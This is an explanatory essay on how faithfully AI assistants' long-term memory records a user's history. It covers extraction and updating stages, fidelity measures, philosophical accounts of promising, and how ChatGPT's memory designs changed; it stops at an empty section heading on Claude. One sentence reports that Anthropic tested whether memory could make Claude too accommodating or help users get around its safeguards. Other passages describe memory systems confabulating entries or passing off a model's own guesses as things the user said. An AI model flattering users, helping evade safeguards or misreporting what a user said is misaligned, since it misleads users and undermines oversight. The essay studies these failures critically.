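# How faithfully AI assistants' long-term memory records a user's history

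## How assistant memory works and what a faithful record requires

Assistant memory is the part of a conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the feature. Typically, a language model writes short notes about the user, and in later conversations the assistant works from these notes more often than from the user's own words. These notes can improve the assistant's answers even when they are a poor record of what the user said.

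Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that her brother is ill. She asks it not to mention him unless she does, and to remind her about the deposit before she signs a lease in June. The assistant agrees to both. In May, in another conversation, she says she is sorting through her brother's flat. Afterwards, the only line in the assistant's memory reads, "User has a brother who is ill."

To see how a system ends up with that line, it helps to start with the information a language model has when it writes a reply.

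### What the model has in front of it

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history of a conversation with every new message. So even within a single chat, continuity comes from software that gives the model the earlier turns along with the latest one. Some services do this for the developer. OpenAI can store a conversation under an identifier, but the model still receives the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for it. Anthropic is testing threads that hold a conversation on its servers, and it deletes them within an hour of their last use.

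Anthropic also points out that Claude may not have written the earlier assistant turns. A developer can write them by hand and send them as part of the history, and the model then continues from exchanges that never happened. Memory notes also reach the model as text, and it has no memory of its own to check them against.

The context window is all the text that a model can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Providers measure the window in tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens for every current Claude model. By comparison, *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, simulated users with about 1,500 exchanges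 each, and a whole history came to roughly 160,000 tokens.

Sending the whole history with every message is expensive and slow, and histories keep growing. Short notes are cheaper and quicker to process. At Anthropic's list price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, a history of that size would add 64 cents to every message, before any saving from caching. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) found that, on their hardware, the model took far longer to read the memory text than the system took to find it.

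People use the word "memory" for several different stores, and a claim about one may be false of another. A transcript is the full original text of a conversation. A memory entry, such as the line about the brother, is a short statement about the user that a model writes and the system stores for later conversations. A memory summary is a longer account of the user that a model writes from many conversations. Products often keep transcripts alongside the entries, and some can search them. "The assistant has lost her request" could therefore be true of the entries even though the March transcript still contains the request.

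### From conversation to reply

Four steps lie between what a user says and what the assistant later does with it.

During extraction, a model selects what to store from a conversation and writes it as candidate entries. Here, it produced the sentence about the brother from the March conversation.

During updating, the system uses the new candidates and the existing entries to produce a revised store. It may change, merge, retire or delete entries. The May remark about the flat should have prompted it to recheck the March entry.

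Retrieval uses the user's new message to select entries from the store, and the system places them in the context window.

In the last step the model takes in that selection and the new message, and writes the reply.

Other writers divide the process similarly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), for instance, lists formation, evolution and retrieval. Products differ in when the steps run. Some write entries during the conversation. Others rely on background synthesis, which composes or revises memory from many past chats outside any conversation. OpenAI calls this "dreaming".

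Chen and colleagues give a compact notation. Let D be the dialogue, E extraction, U updating, M the stored memory, q the user's new question, R retrieval and A the model that answers. Then:

M = U(E(D))

reply = A(R(M, q), q)

Conversations arrive one at a time, so in practice U also takes the old store as input: M_new = U(M_old, E(D_new)). The shorter form is enough to show some consequences.

The question q does not appear in the first line because extraction selects what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. In March, for example, nobody knows how the user will next bring up the lease.

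The dialogue D does not appear in the second line. Suppose another user also says that her brother is ill, but asks for nothing. If both conversations produce the same M, the assistant has no basis for treating the two women differently, whatever they go on to ask. A more capable A would not help, because M does not record how the conversations differed. Giving R access to the transcripts avoids this problem. *JustMem* (2026) does this for questions whose answers a compact memory "can locate but cannot preserve faithfully", such as those about earlier code or detailed plans.

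A runs only when there is a q, so if the user signs her lease without first writing to the assistant, nothing in these two lines produces a reminder. To remind her, the product would need another process that can start without a message from her.

A test of final answers is weak evidence of whether the record is faithful. When the reply is wrong, the score can't be used to tell whether E invented something, U missed a change or A ignored a correct entry. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason for testing the stages separately. A reply can also be correct when the record is faulty. In a controlled test, Deng and Sinchaisri ran a store that did not retire old values when new ones arrived, and 70.3% of the prompts it produced contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. A model that happened to pick the current value would still have been scored as correct.

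### Four measures of fidelity

If an assistant's answers are a poor guide to how faithful its memory is, the record needs to be checked directly. Four measures cover most of what can go wrong: completeness, accuracy, attribution and whether the record is up to date.

Completeness is the share of the information the system should have stored that it did store, and anything missing is an omission. Chen and colleagues compute completeness as recall, the number of correctly extracted points divided by the number that belong in memory. They also compute a version that weights points by importance and gives half credit for partial extraction. The denominator depends on a judgement about what was worth keeping, and a benchmark's designers make that judgement in advance. A single entry can also be incomplete. *SaliMory* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversational agents, contrasts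 "User traveled recently" with "User returned from Japan trip last week". Both are true of the same remark, but the first is so vague that it is nearly useless.

Accuracy is the share of stored entries that the conversations support. A confabulated entry presents something as the user's history that the conversations do not support. Entries are checked against what was said, not against what was true, so "User said in March that her brother was ill" would be accurate even if the doctors were mistaken and the brother was well all along. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines accuracy in this sense by looking at how far ChatGPT's stored memories reflect what users said.

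More complete memories tend to be less accurate. Chen and colleagues planted distractors in their dialogues, false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed, and counted how many each system kept out of memory. MemOS, which stores a great deal, captured 74% of the points it should have but kept out only 45% of the distractors. Memobase captured 15% and kept out 81%. Judging a system requires both figures, because an empty store would contain no false entries.

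Currency means that what the store presents as true now is still true. A stale fact is an entry that was true when the model wrote it, is no longer true, and still counts as current. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) states that a response should treat the latest value as current and include earlier values only when the question is about the past. Currency does not require deleting old entries if they are dated. An entry saying that the brother was ill in March, for example, remains true after he recovers.

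An entry that was accurate when saved can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is outdated once that Saturday has passed. Deng and Sinchaisri attach to each fact an interval during which the store treats it as active, but they warn that this interval may not match the period when the fact is true. If extraction misses a change, the old value remains active. Changes are easiest to miss in an implicit conflict, where a later statement only implies that an earlier entry is no longer true.

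Attribution covers who said something and whether they meant it as a firm statement, a guess, a joke, a plan, a request or a promise. It depends on provenance, the information that links an entry to who said what, where and when. The instructions researchers write for extraction models suggest which errors they expect. *DyadMem* (2026) instructs the model not to take sarcasm or venting literally, and not to count the assistant's paraphrase as something the user said unless the user confirms it. *ContextFact* (2026) forbids turning a plan into a completed action. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a prompt that separates what the user stated or decided from what the assistant suggested, what a third party reported and what remains uncertain.

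Shortened records do especially badly on this measure. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that developers tune memory systems to drop words that aren't needed for the answer, including hedges, attributions and dates. It cites an earlier study by Kwon of "factwashing", which is rewriting that keeps a claim but removes the details that made it checkable. In that study, 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay no longer showed how well supported the claim was, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Ordinary talk about family and plans is surely closer to hearsay than to business email.

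Models may also confuse their own words with a user's. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on word pairs. The experimenters supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. That 38% is worse than guessing between the two possible sources, and it means the models usually attributed their own words to someone else. The percentages may not carry over to assistant memory, because word pairs are very different from a personal history and the models (versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) are not the strongest now in use. But this kind of error would be damaging there, because an assistant's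 guesses would be recorded as facts from the user.

### A useful entry that is a poor record

OpenAI says good memory should carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current. It describes a test of the first aim that rewards a model for using the relevant facts correctly in its reply. These aims are reasonable for a product, and for many entries, a memory that meets them is also roughly faithful. The entry "User is vegetarian", for example, is useful regardless of when or how the user said it.

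The brother entry would also do well on such a test. Suppose in April the user asks for help with a weekend away, and the assistant recommends refundable tickets because of her brother's health. The reply uses a stored fact correctly and fits her situation, but it does exactly what she asked the assistant not to do, because the entry included the fact and left out her request about how to use it. OpenAI does intend such requests to last, since one of its examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again".

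Set against the two conversations, the entry lacks:

- the month, and the fact that the user herself was the source;
- her request not to mention her brother, with its condition, "unless she does";
- her request for a reminder, with its subject (the deposit) and its occasion (signing the lease);
- the assistant's agreement, which turned two requests into two undertakings;
- her remark in May about the flat.

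The promises affect both what the assistant now owes her and how well it can tailor a reply. They also need a different kind of entry from facts. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) uses a fuller format than a single sentence, with fields for the speaker, tense, degree of certainty and source turns. That would correct much of the attribution. But the format allows only one fact per entry, so the illness and the request for silence would be stored separately, and retrieval could return the illness alone. For the request to be effective, retrieval must return it whenever it returns the illness.

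The assistant must also give the reminder at the right time. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment prospective memory. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) store a pending intention as an objective, an optional condition for acting, a mark for whether it applies once or repeatedly, and references to the supporting evidence. For the lease, the objective is to remind her about the deposit, the condition is that she is about to sign, and the reminder applies once. The condition is an event, not a date, and she might sign in the last week of May. Bei and colleagues stress that finding the intention is not enough, because the assistant may need to wait even when a message is related to it. If she asks about removal vans in April, the question relates to the move, but it is too early for the reminder. This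 is difficult for current systems. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) ran language models through a simulated week of deferred tasks, and the best set-up scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time.

The entry's present tense may no longer be accurate. The user may be sorting through her brother's flat because he has died, which is probably the first reading that comes to mind, but he may also have moved into a hospice, gone to live with a relative, or recovered and taken a place elsewhere. He could still be ill, he could be well, or he could be dead, in which case even "has a brother" is in doubt. Leaving the entry alone risks keeping a stale fact, while rewriting it as "User's brother has died" risks inventing one, since she has not said so. A more careful update would keep her words and the month: "In May, user said she was sorting through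 her brother's flat; she did not say why."

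## Why what is owed depends on what happened

Keeping the user's own words and the month makes an entry more accurate. Promises give a further reason to record both, because whether anyone owes her a reminder in June depends on what the two parties said in March. Someone could know everything about her present situation, including her lease, her brother and her wishes, and still be unable to tell from it whether anyone had promised her anything. Philosophers have mostly studied this dependence on the past in promises between people, and they disagree about what explains it.

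### Duties that come from earlier acts

In *The Right and the Good*, the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) says that an ordinary person keeping a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". In his account, the person acts because he promised, usually without estimating the consequences.

Ross treats that reason as distinct from others. An act is a *prima facie* duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if no other moral consideration counted against it. Relieving distress is another such feature. When two such duties conflict, a person has to judge which matters more in the circumstances, and Ross offers no formula for this. He would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident, but he thinks he would then have to make it up to the friend somehow.

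Three of the duties on Ross's list come from past events. Fidelity rests on one's own promises, reparation on one's own wrongs, and gratitude on what other people have done for one. Beneficence rests only on the fact that there are people whose lives one can improve. The purpose of a promise is to create an obligation, whereas injuries and favours create one incidentally. Ross includes implicit promises, meaning conduct that intentionally leads someone to count on one's behaving in a certain way. A person who nods at "keep this to yourself" and goes on listening has probably made one.

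Ross's main opponent was G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. On Moore's view, a past promise matters only through its effects. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 for someone he had promised nothing. He doubts that anyone would think the extra unit justified breaking the promise.

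A defender of Moore can reply that the sum leaves out the effect on people's general confidence in promises. Keeping a promise strengthens that confidence and breaking one weakens it, so the totals are 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it. Ross answers by raising the benefit of breaking the promise to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is tiny. After subtracting y, breaking the promise still comes out ahead by z, so Moore's view requires one to break it. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody will learn whether he keeps it, so general confidence is not at stake, yet he still seems bound.

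These arguments depend on the reader sharing Ross's reaction, which he admits he cannot prove correct. The reaction is common, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) counts the judgement that people ought to keep their promises among the most obvious and widely shared in ethics.

### The same June with and without a promise

Suppose Ruth, the woman with the lease, had turned to a colleague, Tom. The example uses a person because it is harder to say whether software can promise anything. In one version, she asks him over lunch in March to remind her about the deposit before she signs, and he promises he will. In the other, they talk about the lease over the same lunch, but she asks for nothing. In both versions, Ruth and Tom have forgotten the conversation by June.

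Everything about June is now the same in both versions: the lease, the landlord, the amount Ruth stands to lose, what she and Tom believe, and what is in Tom's diary. But Tom owes her a reminder in the first version, and only what any helpful colleague would owe her in the second. If a recording of the lunch turned up the day after she signed, it would show that Tom had something to apologise for in the first version, while in the second he could only say he was sorry about her deposit, as anyone could.

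Different pasts may well always leave different traces, so that no two presents match exactly. But the example only needs the two Junes to be alike in every present respect that could plausibly affect what Tom owes Ruth. A trace of the promise doesn't affect what he owes her, because it is only evidence of the promise, and his reason for reminding her is the promise itself.

The case is compatible with the claim that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. These two situations do differ in another way, because only one of them contains a promise in March. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* calls the properties on which others supervene the base. The claim survives if the base includes the past, but fails if the base contains only present facts. What people owe each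 other at a given time is therefore not fixed by the other facts about that time alone, though it may be fixed by those facts together with the history up to then.

An artwork's value may also depend on its history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* argues that if two intrinsically identical objects can differ aesthetically, their aesthetic properties must depend partly on relations to other things, possibly their origin or historical context. Moore took a stricter view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience, that "two things cannot differ in quality without differing in intrinsic nature". Even if that is true of qualities, it is not true of debts and promises, because nothing intrinsic to Tom or Ruth in June settles what he owes her.

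A memory store is a present fact, so it belongs in P, and two users with identical stores may be owed different things. This is true however accurately the store describes the user's present. A profile could get every detail of Ruth's life in June right and still leave out Tom's promise.

### Three accounts of what makes a promise binding

Knowing what made the promise binding helps decide which parts of the past to record. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, John Rawls traces the obligation to a social practice. Promises exist only because there are rules for making them, just as home runs exist only because of the rules of baseball. The central rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. This rule is morally binding because of fairness. A person who has willingly taken the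 benefits of a just institution must do his part in it, and someone who breaks a promise free-rides on everyone else's reliability.

On this account, the facts that matter about March are whether Tom said the words, whether he said them voluntarily and deliberately, and whether anything excused him. It also matters, as background, that the practice of promising was just and that Tom had taken advantage of it. What Ruth was thinking hardly matters.

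T. M. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts accounts like Rawls's with those on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His own account is of the second kind. He objects that the practice view identifies the wrong victim, because it makes a broken promise an offence against the practice and everyone who relies on it, when the person Tom has let down is Ruth. Scanlon's alternative, which he calls Principle F, has six conditions. Applied to the lunch, they are:

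1. Tom voluntarily and intentionally leads Ruth to expect that he will remind her, unless she agrees that he need not.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of this.
3. He acts in order to give her that assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has given it.
4. Ruth knows that he has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Tom intends her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. Ruth knows that he has this knowledge and this intention.

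If all six conditions hold, Tom must remind Ruth unless he has some special justification for not doing so or she consents. The conditions do not use the word "promise". Most of the past facts they mention are about minds: what Ruth wanted and expected, what Tom was trying to do, and what each knew about the other. Even a full transcript is only evidence of these facts.

Critics have raised two objections to Scanlon's account. The first is that it is circular, because Ruth's best reason for expecting a reminder is that Tom is obliged to give one, but on this account he isn't obliged until she expects it. The second concerns promises that nobody believes. Scanlon himself describes a friend who has broken so many promises that the lender no longer expects to be repaid. The friend surely still owes the money. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace have proposed a mixed view in which the practice of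 promising explains why there is an obligation at all, while the disappointed expectation explains why breaking the promise wrongs the promisee in particular.

David Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, distinguishes promising from predicting and argues that promises do not exist mainly to inform people about what will happen. Suppose Tom had said, "I'll almost certainly end up reminding you, because I always fuss about deposits." Tom would have to be sincere, have good grounds, and warn Ruth if his prediction looked likely to turn out false, but he would not have to make it come true. A promise would oblige him to remind her, even though a prediction may be the better guide to what will happen. In one of Owens's examples, a man tells someone who would rather he stayed away from a party that a vaccine will keep him in bed. If it doesn't, he may go, perhaps after giving some warning.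 If he had given the same assurance by announcing that he intended to stay away, he might well have had to do so.

Owens explains the difference by an interest in authority. People often want the right to decide what someone else must do, and a promise gives them that right over one act. After the lunch, it is up to Ruth whether Tom has to remind her, so she can release him. Owens's theory also explains why Tom creates no duty to perform if he says "I'll remind you, but I'm not promising", even though her expectation stays much the same. Liberman (2020) groups the theory with others on which people can change their obligations directly, by declaring that they are doing so.

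It follows that nobody can promise by accident. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, arguing that a person promises if others can reasonably take their behavior as a promise. Owens answers with a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes through his own wedding thinking it is a rehearsal with a stand-in for the bride. He appears to have bound himself to the supposed stand-in, but surely he does not have to give up the woman he meant to marry.

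For Owens, then, what Tom owes depends on whether he communicated an intention to bind himself, whether Ruth accepted, and whether she has since released him, but not on what she expects. He supports this with the example of a person who resents being bound so much that extracting a promise from him makes him less likely to act. The promise still binds him, so its force cannot come from making anyone more confident that he will act. The authority account has its own trouble with promises to the dead, who cannot exercise authority over anyone. Owens also concedes that he finds one kind of promise baffling, in which a smoker makes the only tobacconist in town promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later, and then comes in and asks for some.

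Owens's argument about prediction seems stronger, because people constantly draw that distinction in ordinary talk. But someone keeping a record does not have to settle the dispute. The entry "Tom will remind Ruth about the deposit" could come from a prediction, a statement of intention or a promise, and it omits facts that, on any of the three accounts, decide whether Tom owes her anything.

### Obligations that build up over time

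Some of what people owe each other comes from more than a single conversation. In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Kolodny (2010) asks why friends and relatives have claims on us that strangers lack. Brewer-Davis discusses his answer in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History* and reports Kolodny's example of two travellers. The first is helped along the road by many people. He owes each of them thanks, and once he has returned their favours he can move on. The second receives the same help from a single companion and comes to have an open-ended reason to care about that companion.

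Kolodny's explanation is that the right response to a long history with one person resembles the right responses to its individual encounters, but is not just their sum. He calls this relation resonance. He thinks a history of injuries also calls for a response, such as resentment from the injured person and reparation from the other, but not for loyalty.

Brewer-Davis objects that he never says why separate encounters matter, or why it should matter that they were all with one person. Two people may become friends over a weekly cup of coffee even though no single cup makes any difference. She thinks the encounters matter because people influence each other whenever they meet, and this mutual influence connects them psychologically.

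The disagreement affects what a record must contain. If Kolodny is right, a list of encounters would supply much of what is needed, as long as it showed who was involved each time. An entry saying only that the traveller "received help on the road" would not be enough, because it would fit both men. If Brewer-Davis is right, even a complete list of favours and promises would miss part of the relational history, because it would not show how the two people had changed each other.

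### What a false record can excuse

Suppose Tom did promise in March and wrote the promise on a task list that he shares with a colleague. In May the colleague ticks the wrong line, so the list shows that Tom has reminded Ruth. Tom checks the list in June, sees the tick and says nothing to Ruth, who signs and loses her deposit.

Given the facts, Tom ought to have reminded her, although his evidence gave him no reason to. Ross thinks the real question about right action is what someone ought to do given the facts. He says that someone who acted on partial knowledge and later learned everything might see that a different act had been right, and add that nobody should blame them for what they did.

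Ross illustrates this with a borrowed book that he has promised to return by post. If he packs it carelessly and it arrives, he has done his duty. If he packs it carefully and a dishonest postman steals it, he has not, although he deserves more praise than in the first case. Ross argues that he would have to send another copy after the theft, which shows that he had not yet done his duty.

Others think that what a person must do depends on the evidence. On this view, Tom had to do whatever gave him the best prospect of keeping his promise, and given the tick on the list, keeping quiet may have been enough. The view is attractive because it never requires people to act on facts they could not have known. But the promise still binds him on this view. If Tom had discovered the mistake an hour before Ruth signed, he would have had to ring her at once because of what he had promised in March.

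So the tick may excuse Tom, but it does not release him from his promise, because only Ruth can do that and she has not. He is excused only if he had good reason to trust the list. If he knew that his colleague often ticked the wrong line, he should have checked with her or with Ruth. Similarly, if the list contained a promise that Tom never made, it would be reasonable for him to keep it, but Ruth would have no claim on him if he did not.

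### Blame for forgetting

In the first version of the story, Tom simply forgot, and there was no false tick. People blame each other for forgetting, even though nobody chooses to. Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) opens with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She had never decided that the day didn't matter, but she was mortified and rang to apologise. She argues that what we notice and remember tends to reflect what we judge to be important, so the friend can fairly ask her to answer for the judgement that the lapse seems to reveal.

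The explanation works less well when forgetting reveals no such judgement. Tom has something to answer for if he forgot because Ruth's affairs never seemed worth writing down, but probably not if he forgot because of a concussion. Some philosophers look instead at whether the person had the relevant capacities, such as the ability to remember. Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility is a single thing. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith, 2012) defends a unified account against David Shoemaker, who finds three distinct conceptions of responsibility in our moral practices. If Shoemaker is right, a forgotten birthday might count against someone in one sense but not another.

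Avishai Margalit's *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) asks whether there is a duty to remember. Margalit describes the public anger at an army officer who could not recall the name of a soldier who had died under his command. He distinguishes thick relations, such as those with family and friends, from the thin relations we have with strangers simply as fellow human beings. He places most duties to remember within thick relations, where remembering is part of caring about someone.

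A promise to a stranger involves no such relation, but a person who makes one must take reasonable steps to keep it, including making sure not to forget it. This duty to remember comes from the promise, and a note in a diary would satisfy it. A note would help the officer less, because people were angry that he needed one.

### What a record of a promise must carry

The accounts of promising disagree about why Tom owes Ruth a reminder. A record that is to be of use on any of them needs the following:

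- **Who spoke, and to whom.** Tom owes the reminder to Ruth and to nobody else, and only Ruth can release him.
- **Force.** The record must show whether the words were a promise, a prediction, a wish, a joke or part of a hypothesis. "If I took the flat, I'd want you to remind me" asks for nothing yet. The speaker's exact words are usually the best evidence, including any "but I'm not promising".
- **Content and conditions.** A reminder "before she signs" is worthless afterwards.
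- **Time.** The order of events can change the result. If Ruth tells Tom not to bother and he promises again a week later, he owes her the reminder. If she told him not to bother after the second promise, he does not.
- **Acceptance.** Until Tom agrees, Ruth has only made a request. If he makes the offer, she can refuse it. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on another person. Owens adds that silence usually counts as acceptance, because most people welcome a promise. Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance can also come after the obligation has begun, so it may need a date of its own.
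- **What happened afterwards.** Release and fulfilment both end the obligation. A breach does not end matters in the same way, since the person who broke the promise now has something to make up for. Deleting the entry at that point would remove the reason for an apology.

A condition is probably the easiest part of a request to lose, because the request still looks like a sensible instruction without it. In March the user asked her assistant not to mention her brother unless she did, and in May she brought up his flat. If the record contained only "Do not mention user's brother", the assistant would have to avoid a subject she had just raised. If the record included her condition, the assistant could ask how he is. It would still have to judge whether she had lifted the request for good or only for that conversation, and to do that it would need her exact words from both months.

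## How ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants write their memories

Whether an assistant still has Ruth's exact words from March depends on which product she uses and when she used it. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each made more than one change to what their assistants record about a user. Some of these designs could have given the model her own messages, while others could have given it only a sentence or two that a model had written about them. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also have memory features, but they may work differently from those of ChatGPT and Claude.

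### ChatGPT's list of saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory on a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT can pick up a detail by itself. For example, if a user mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, ChatGPT may later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. The model wrote these memories during the conversation and saved them to a list that the user could read and delete entries from. From September 2024, ChatGPT told users when it had changed the list.

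This system seems to have selected most memories itself, although OpenAI now says it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. About 96% of the 2,050 entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* arose without any request to remember, according to Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise*.

The entries included little information about where they came from. OpenAI said at launch that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and that deleting a chat didn't delete the memories made from it. If Ruth had found "User has a brother who is ill" on her list in May, nothing in the entry would have led her back to the chat where she set conditions on mentioning him.

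They also went out of date. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of two contradictory memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The second doesn't mention the first, so a system that only adds entries will keep both.

### Summaries of past chats

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats. It kept the list of saved memories and added what it called "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". The first version of dreaming, OpenAI's background synthesis process, produced these insights.

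An investigation by Johann Rehberger indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's conversations, revised it often, and inserted it into the context at the start of every new chat. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, first guessed that ChatGPT searched old conversations, but changed his mind after reading Rehberger's investigation.

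Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. It described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans" and dated the evidence between June and October 2024. It also mentioned his taste for comic personas, including a walrus with a Russian accent, and classed 25% of his recent messages as "good interaction quality". A model's printout may not match the stored text exactly. If this printout is close to the stored text, the summary kept rough dates and some indication of how often a subject came up, but replaced his sentences with a model's description of them.

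Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers these systems, found that ChatGPT also gave new chats a history of the user's latest conversations. It listed each conversation's time and topic and quoted selected messages from the user, but none of the assistant's replies. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, found this reassuring because the model's mistakes in one chat were less likely to spoil the next.

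The same choice has a drawback for Ruth. Her request for a reminder might reach a new chat word for word but without the assistant's agreement, so the model would have no sign that anyone had accepted it.

How much of a user's history ChatGPT could draw on depended partly on the plan. Free users received a lighter version of memory in June 2025, which OpenAI described as giving short-term continuity. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported that paying users got an update in January 2026 that made ChatGPT better at bringing up specific details from old chats.

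### Dreaming V3

OpenAI announced its current system on 4 June 2026, and calls it Dreaming V3 when comparing it with earlier ones. Until then, dreaming had supplemented the saved list because OpenAI considered dreaming "never sufficient as a standalone memory system". The background process now composes the memory from many conversations and revises it over time. Users see a summary page where they can correct details and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. Ruth could at least record her request about her brother there, along with its condition. Users can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the option.

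Memory also draws on more sources than it used to. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, though the sources vary by plan and region. Emails make attribution harder because many of them contain other people's claims. If Ruth's landlord writes in an email that she has agreed to a larger deposit, a faithful memory has to record that the landlord said so, not that Ruth agreed.

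In a new chat, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the reply. OpenAI describes how ChatGPT selects this context only in general terms and warns that the summary page does not show everything ChatGPT can use. Transcripts stay in the chat history unless the user deletes them.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. It explains that details drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is more helpful to remember. A promise might be lost this way. The deposit isn't useful in any conversation in April, so a process that keeps what has recently been helpful could drop it before June.

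OpenAI seems not to have changed how ChatGPT writes memories this autumn. The *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October list no such change, and neither does the copy in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* for November and the first days of December. Two additions are relevant to Ruth's case. Since 20 October, users have been able to lock a chat, and messages they send while it is locked do not personalise their regular chats. Since 29 September, some subscribers have also had "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and can text the user first. A dot could in principle send Ruth her reminder without waiting for a message from her, if her request had reached it.

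### From "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore"

OpenAI gives an example of how dreaming keeps memory current. Before a user's trip, her memory reads "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the system revises it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

The revision solves the problem of outdated memories. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user back home in California asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT recommends a McDonald's in Singapore, where it is five in the morning, when it uses a stale memory, but suggests restaurants near her home when it uses the new one.

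The new sentence differs from the old one in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. Adding the year prevents "July" from later being read as any July, and is safe if the system recorded when the user spoke. Dropping the future tense is also safe, since July 2026 has passed. But "went" also means that the trip took place, and the date alone isn't evidence of that, because people cancel trips. If the user asked for a dinner recommendation while she was in Singapore, the past tense is well supported. If she never mentioned the trip again, the system has a record only of her plan and its date, and the accurate entry would be "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026".

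OpenAI says that dreaming updates memories automatically as time passes, but doesn't say whether dreaming looks for evidence that a planned event happened. The extraction instructions in *ContextFact* forbid recording a plan as a completed action. In Ruth's case, such an update could change "is signing a lease in June" to "signed a lease in June 2026" while she was still arguing with the landlord, and her reminder would then look out of date.

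### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI tests all three of its aims for memory by scoring replies. To test whether replies carry context forward, it uses prompts such as a request for equipment compatible with "my photography setup". To test whether replies follow preferences, it might check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. To test whether memory stays current, it uses prompts whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed.

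The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* report the scores below, which come from OpenAI's internal evaluations. Neither article gives a 2024 score for staying current.

| Aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
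| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Despite these large gains, about one time-dependent prompt in four still gets a wrong answer. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the memory, because OpenAI does not say whether the same model wrote the replies in all three years. A better model would probably score higher even with the same notes.

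Like any test of final answers, these tests can also miss a false memory entry. If the user cancelled her trip but ChatGPT recorded that she went, it would still pass by recommending take-out near her home.

OpenAI describes no direct test of its memory, in which each entry would be compared with the transcript it came from. Anthropic reports extensive testing before it extended Claude's memory to individual subscribers, but these tests were about safety. According to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams*, they covered whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. Outside the companies, Chen and colleagues checked entries against simulated dialogues, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* checked ChatGPT's saved entries against what users had said. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the memory that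 Dreaming V3 composes, or for Claude's.

### Claude's three designs in a year

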